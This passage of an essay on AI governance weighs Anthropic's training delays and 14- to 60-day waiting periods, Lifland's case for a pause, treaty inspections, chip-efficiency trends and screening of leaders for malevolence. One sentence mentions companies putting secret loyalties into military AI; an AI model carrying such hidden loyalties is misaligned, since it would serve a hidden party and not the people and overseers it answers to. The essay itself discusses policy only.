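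So far the companies have mostly acted alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low.

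The two descriptions are compatible. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods with existing models during the six weeks, so most of the progress towards dangerous AI continues. The delay also had a different purpose, to make one model safer and harder to steal. If it slows progress so little, careful developers can accept such delays more often than they tend to claim.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days of all companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's. These are the estimated delays if developers kept to the waits throughout the intelligence explosion:

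| Wait | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of one year. If China didn't adopt the longer wait, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up about 30 to 80 per cent of an American lead of 6 to 12 months.

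### Stopping

Some critics think that slowing down is not enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when he thinks the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

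Lifland argues for a pause because he thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. The United States is less than about a year ahead of China, so it can't slow down for that long alone. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, while the government tries very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race regardless, he would have developers resume as slowly as they can without losing the race.

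Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland's fallback shows that he and Amodei disagree more about whether the Chinese government is determined to race, and how many years of safety work remain, than about what to do if it is. A three-month pause would test whether China is determined to race, but it would use up a quarter to half of the American lead.

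Any lasting agreement would need inspections. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but that ban had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

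AI falls somewhere between the two. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but they can't see when a researcher has found a better training method. Suppose better methods cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A system that first needed 90,000 chips would need 10,000 after two years and about 1,100 after four. A chip limit that was safe when the treaty began would soon be too high, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

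A halt could also make a later monopoly more likely. If factories kept making chips during the halt, whoever broke the agreement first could use all of them at once and might jump far ahead. And if governments exempted their own military research, a few officials would have advanced AI while nobody else did, so an agreement meant to prevent tyranny also has to cover the governments that enforce it.

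A compulsory halt in the United States, by law or court order, would keep American developers from losing ground to one another, as they can when they delay voluntarily. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so supporters of an American lead would regard it as a disaster. It might also encourage the federal government to take over the work.

### Screening people for power

Even if all of these measures succeeded, somebody would still have to run the companies, inspectorates and armies. Althaus and Baumann proposed developing tests for malevolence that people can't fake and using them on candidates for very powerful positions, but no such test exists yet.

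An imperfect test could still help. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It flags 135 people, 95 of them wrongly, and the malevolent share falls from 5 per cent of all candidates to about 1.2 per cent of those who pass. That many false positives would be intolerable in a criminal trial, but they are easier to accept here because nobody has a right to run an AI company. If malevolent candidates learn to cheat and the test catches only 20 per cent of them, the share falls only to about 4.5 per cent, and everyone trusts those who pass more than they should.

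The examiners would also become very powerful. Iran's Guardian Council decides who may run for president and uses that power to keep out candidates who might change the system. A test of temperament would miss many fanatics, but a test of beliefs would let its designers exclude their opponents. Screening is therefore easiest to defend for appointed jobs, such as leading an AI project, where a board could also interview people who have worked under the candidate. For elected office, it is safer to give voters better information and let them decide.

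### What the four views could agree on

People who want better actors to win, people who oppose racing, and people who worry about usurpers or about character could all support better protection against theft, as long as it restrains executives too. None of them wants a company to put secret loyalties into military AI. They could also agree on audits with full access to models and training data, protection for whistleblowers, and several independent suppliers for the armed forces. These measures slow development somewhat, but they don't require anyone to decide whether Beijing or Washington is the greater danger.

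Export controls cause the clearest disagreement. Those who want democracies to win the race consider the controls essential, opponents of racing fear how Beijing would react, and those who worry about a domestic power grab ask who would control the resulting lead. A single national project divides even the supporters of an American victory, since it would improve security but put the whole effort within one president's reach.

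All four could support a verified slowdown if China accepted real inspections. Amodei already wants to coordinate with China, and Lifland would resume development if China refused. They disagree about what the United States should do before it knows whether China will agree. Lifland would have it stop development first and then negotiate, while Amodei would have it negotiate while keeping its lead.
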